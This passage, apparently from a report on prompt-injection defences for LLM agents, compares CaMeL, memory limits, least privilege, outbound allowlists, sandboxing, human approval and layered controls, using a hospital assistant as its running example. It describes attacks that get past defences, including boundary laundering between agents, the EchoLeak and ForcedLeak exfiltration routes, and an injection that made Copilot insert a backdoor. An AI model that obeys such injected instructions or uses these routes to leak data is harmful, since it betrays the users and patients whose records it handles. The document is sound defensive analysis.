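Instruction–data separation goes further by keeping outside text away from the model that makes decisions. Usually a second model, with no tools, reads the text and returns an answer. Some researchers instead alter a single model so that it represents instructions and data differently. Both approaches make conversation more awkward because the application can't freely mix the user's messages with the text it has read.

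### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with two separate models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that sets out the steps.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
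3. When a step involves understanding outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. It stores that model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model doesn't see.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks this information against the developers' policies.

If an attacker planted an instruction in a knowledge base article for the hospital's assistant to email a patient's record to a stranger, CaMeL would expose only its quarantined model to the instruction, and that model can't send email. The attacker could still corrupt a value this model returns, such as the recipient's address. A policy that allows the record to go only to approved staff could then block the email. But CaMeL can't check whether a dosage in the article is correct.

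Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent gives tasks to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
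| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In the few attacks that got past CaMeL running on each agent, one agent put outside text into its message to another, and the receiving agent treated the whole message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects an instruction that contains a tool's output.

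The averages slightly overstate how much CaMeL helps, because two older models account for most of the improvement. The attacks also came from a fixed benchmark, so the zeros don't show how CaMeL would do against an adaptive attacker. Its design is a better reason to expect it to resist one, because the quarantined model has no tools and rewording an injection doesn't give it any.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable" to that of an undefended agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to write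 its program before seeing any results, so the drop may keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

CaMeL also has some weaknesses. Outside text can influence which planned branch a program takes, and the interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies between values. The experiments used no policies on data, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the plan. A hospital would have to write those policies itself.

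### Limits on memory and retrieval

To keep injected instructions out of later sessions, NVIDIA recommends filtering data before the application stores it, letting users see and delete their memories, and requiring approval for changes to shared data. The application should also record where each stored item came from, so the hospital can find and remove everything from a poisoned source.

These limits don't stop single-session attacks or remove an email that is still in a mailbox. Approving memories one at a time may also miss gradual poisoning, as in the attack on OpenClaw, where each message looked ordinary. With stricter limits on memory, people have to repeat their preferences and explain more of the background. Regularly erasing all memory is more thorough, but it also deletes useful information.

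For retrieval, Brodt and colleagues describe keeping safety-critical material in a separate index, which the application searches alongside the general one. The hospital could put its approved dosing rules there so that a planted article couldn't displace them, although it could still contradict them.

### Least privilege for tools

Least privilege means giving an application only the access it needs for the current task, such as a database account limited to the current patient's records. A hijacked assistant can still misuse that access. Least privilege takes a lot of work to build because someone has to decide what access each task needs, and users lose functionality when that person forgets something.

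Progent checks every tool call against a policy outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested it on three applications, where between 0% and 58% of attacks succeeded without a defence. With Progent, an average of 4.2% of standard attacks succeeded, and 2.6% of attacks designed to beat Progent. The latter should succeed more often than standard attacks, so they were probably weak. They used a single handwritten template, whereas Kurakin and colleagues' agents rewrote their attacks hundreds of times.

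### Restricted outbound connections

If an application can contact only approved addresses, an attacker has fewer ways to receive stolen data. This also hinders command and control, because the application can't fetch new instructions from an unapproved site. NVIDIA suggests removing web addresses from the model's output and using a content security policy to limit where the browser can connect.

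The restriction fails if an attacker can send data through an approved address, as EchoLeak did with a Microsoft service. Brodt and colleagues report that in the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers paid $5 for an expired domain that was still approved. Somebody therefore has to keep checking who owns each approved site and what it does with requests.

A short allowlist barely limits the hospital's assistant, which needs only a few services. It would make a research agent much less useful, because that agent has to visit sites nobody could list in advance.

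Applications can also check the model's output before anyone sees it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, and the strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds of attack. An output filter prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attackers in these tests were users typing directly into the application. Filtering is harder when the sensitive material is a whole patient record that the attacker can have the model rephrase.

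### Sandboxing

A proper sandbox would have contained the Flowise attacks. However, a sandbox doesn't protect anything inside it, such as the passwords that developers give a coding agent, or prevent harmful actions through permitted tools, such as an email to the wrong person. It also makes an agent much less convenient to use when the agent's job is to change real files or systems, because every useful change has to leave the sandbox.

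### User confirmation

Asking a person to approve an action can stop an attack that has got past every other control, if the person understands what they are approving. According to Brodt and colleagues, a prompt injection made GitHub Copilot insert a backdoor that could pass a human code review. The application also has to wait for approval before it acts. Notion AI saved its edits before the user approved them, which was enough to leak data.

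People who see too many approval requests are likely to approve them without reading. NVIDIA recommends requiring approval or an automatic policy check only for actions that can change something or expose data. The orchestrator should write the approval request and show the real recipient and the exact data. If a hijacked model writes it, the attacker may control the description as well as the action.

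### Comparing controls by cost

Nagaraja and Bahsi used their attack trees to compare sets of controls for the hospital. They gave each control a cost from 1 (a small configuration change that users don't notice) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme with significant changes for users). They then changed the ratings of the steps that each control affects and recalculated the exploitability scores.

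Strong multi-factor authentication reduces the score for a stolen login from 2.84 to 1.23, at cost level 3. Endpoint protection, which detects malware on users' devices, reduces the score for an infected device from 3.89 to 2.22, at cost level 2. Four strategies were compared for the whole prompt-injection path.

| Strategy | Controls | Exploitability | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
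| No controls | None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect one foothold | Tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all footholds | Stronger logins, approved devices, narrower permissions, encrypted connections | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Protect the injection step | Clean up and delimit text, add rules against overriding instructions | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect both | All foothold controls, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

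On these numbers, protecting all the footholds is the best option because it gives the lowest score without the staffing that human approval requires. Adding approval doesn't lower the score further, because the path's score is the lower of its two stages' scores and protecting the footholds has already brought that down to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see approval as a useful last resort, and recommend protecting the injection step when a hospital can't easily change its infrastructure.

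The ranking depends on the tree's mistaken assumption that an indirect injection requires one of the five footholds. Suppose the attacker only has to place text in a public source that the assistant reads, a step that would itself score 3.89. Protecting logins and devices then leaves the path at its original score of 7.5. Protecting the injection step lowers the score to 5.9, and adding human approval lowers it to 5.3. Protecting logins and devices, the top-ranked strategy in the paper, therefore ranks last for attacks like EchoLeak.

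The costs are also hard to compare. The cost is listed as "2–3" for protecting all five footholds and "3" for protecting one, although the larger strategy includes the smaller one. The range covers the cost levels of the individual controls, not their total, so a hospital can't use it to work out which strategy gives the most protection for its money.

The comparison also leaves out much of the benefit of assuming that injection succeeds, because Nagaraja and Bahsi keep the impact fixed. A control that only reduces the damage therefore can't improve the score. Restricting outbound connections might prevent a theft without changing any of these numbers. But delimiters around outside text can lower the exploitability of the injection step from 3.89 to 2.22, even though an adaptive attacker may get past them.

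Monitoring doesn't change the scores either, because Nagaraja and Bahsi count only controls that make a single attack harder to carry out. They accept that monitoring reduces risk by helping a hospital respond sooner, but a hospital that chose controls by these scores alone would have no reason to use it. One cheap form of monitoring is a canary token, a fake entry planted among real records that raises an alarm if it leaves the system.

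For attacks on the orchestrator, protecting the attack step lowers exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62, the same reduction as protecting all the preconditions. The controls on the attack step include a list of permitted tasks, checks on their order and signed responses from other agents. Ordinary code can enforce all of these, so the reduction is easier to believe than the one for delimiters.

### Layers that fail together

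Suppose the hospital has four barriers against an injected article: a filter on incoming text, the main model's training, a reviewer model that checks tool requests, and a limit on outbound connections. Assume for simplicity that each lets through half the attacks that reach it. If the barriers fail independently, 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of attacks get past all four.

But if the filter, the main model and the reviewer all use the same language model, wording that misleads one may also mislead the others.

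| How the barriers fail | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| All four independently | 6.25% |
| The three that use the same model together, the outbound limit independently | 25% |
| All four together | 50% |

The last row is the worst possible case, because the share that passes all four can't be larger than the share that passes any one. This case could apply if the hospital replaced the outbound limit with another check by the same model. Brodt and colleagues give a similar warning about systems where several agents vote on whether to allow an action. Using a different company's model may help, but some attacks work on both models.

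*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that adding a detector of a different kind makes evasion harder than improving an existing one does. It suggests checking things an attacker can't easily change, such as where text came from. This advice makes sense, but barriers of different kinds can still fail one after another. EchoLeak got past a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy, each for a different reason.

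Repeated attempts weaken the two kinds of barrier differently. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 6.25% chance of success on each would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Repetition doesn't raise the attacker's chances in this way against a list of approved addresses, because the list either contains a usable address or doesn't. Once somebody finds such an address, it works every time until the hospital removes it. Attackers can also reuse successful wording. When Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker kept a record of what had worked, the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted for 150 attempts fell from 35% to 5%.

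A hospital can test its barriers on the same set of attacks to see whether they miss the same ones. If a reviewer model stops 50% of all attacks but only 10% of those that get past the filter, it adds much less protection than the hospital would expect from its overall success rate.
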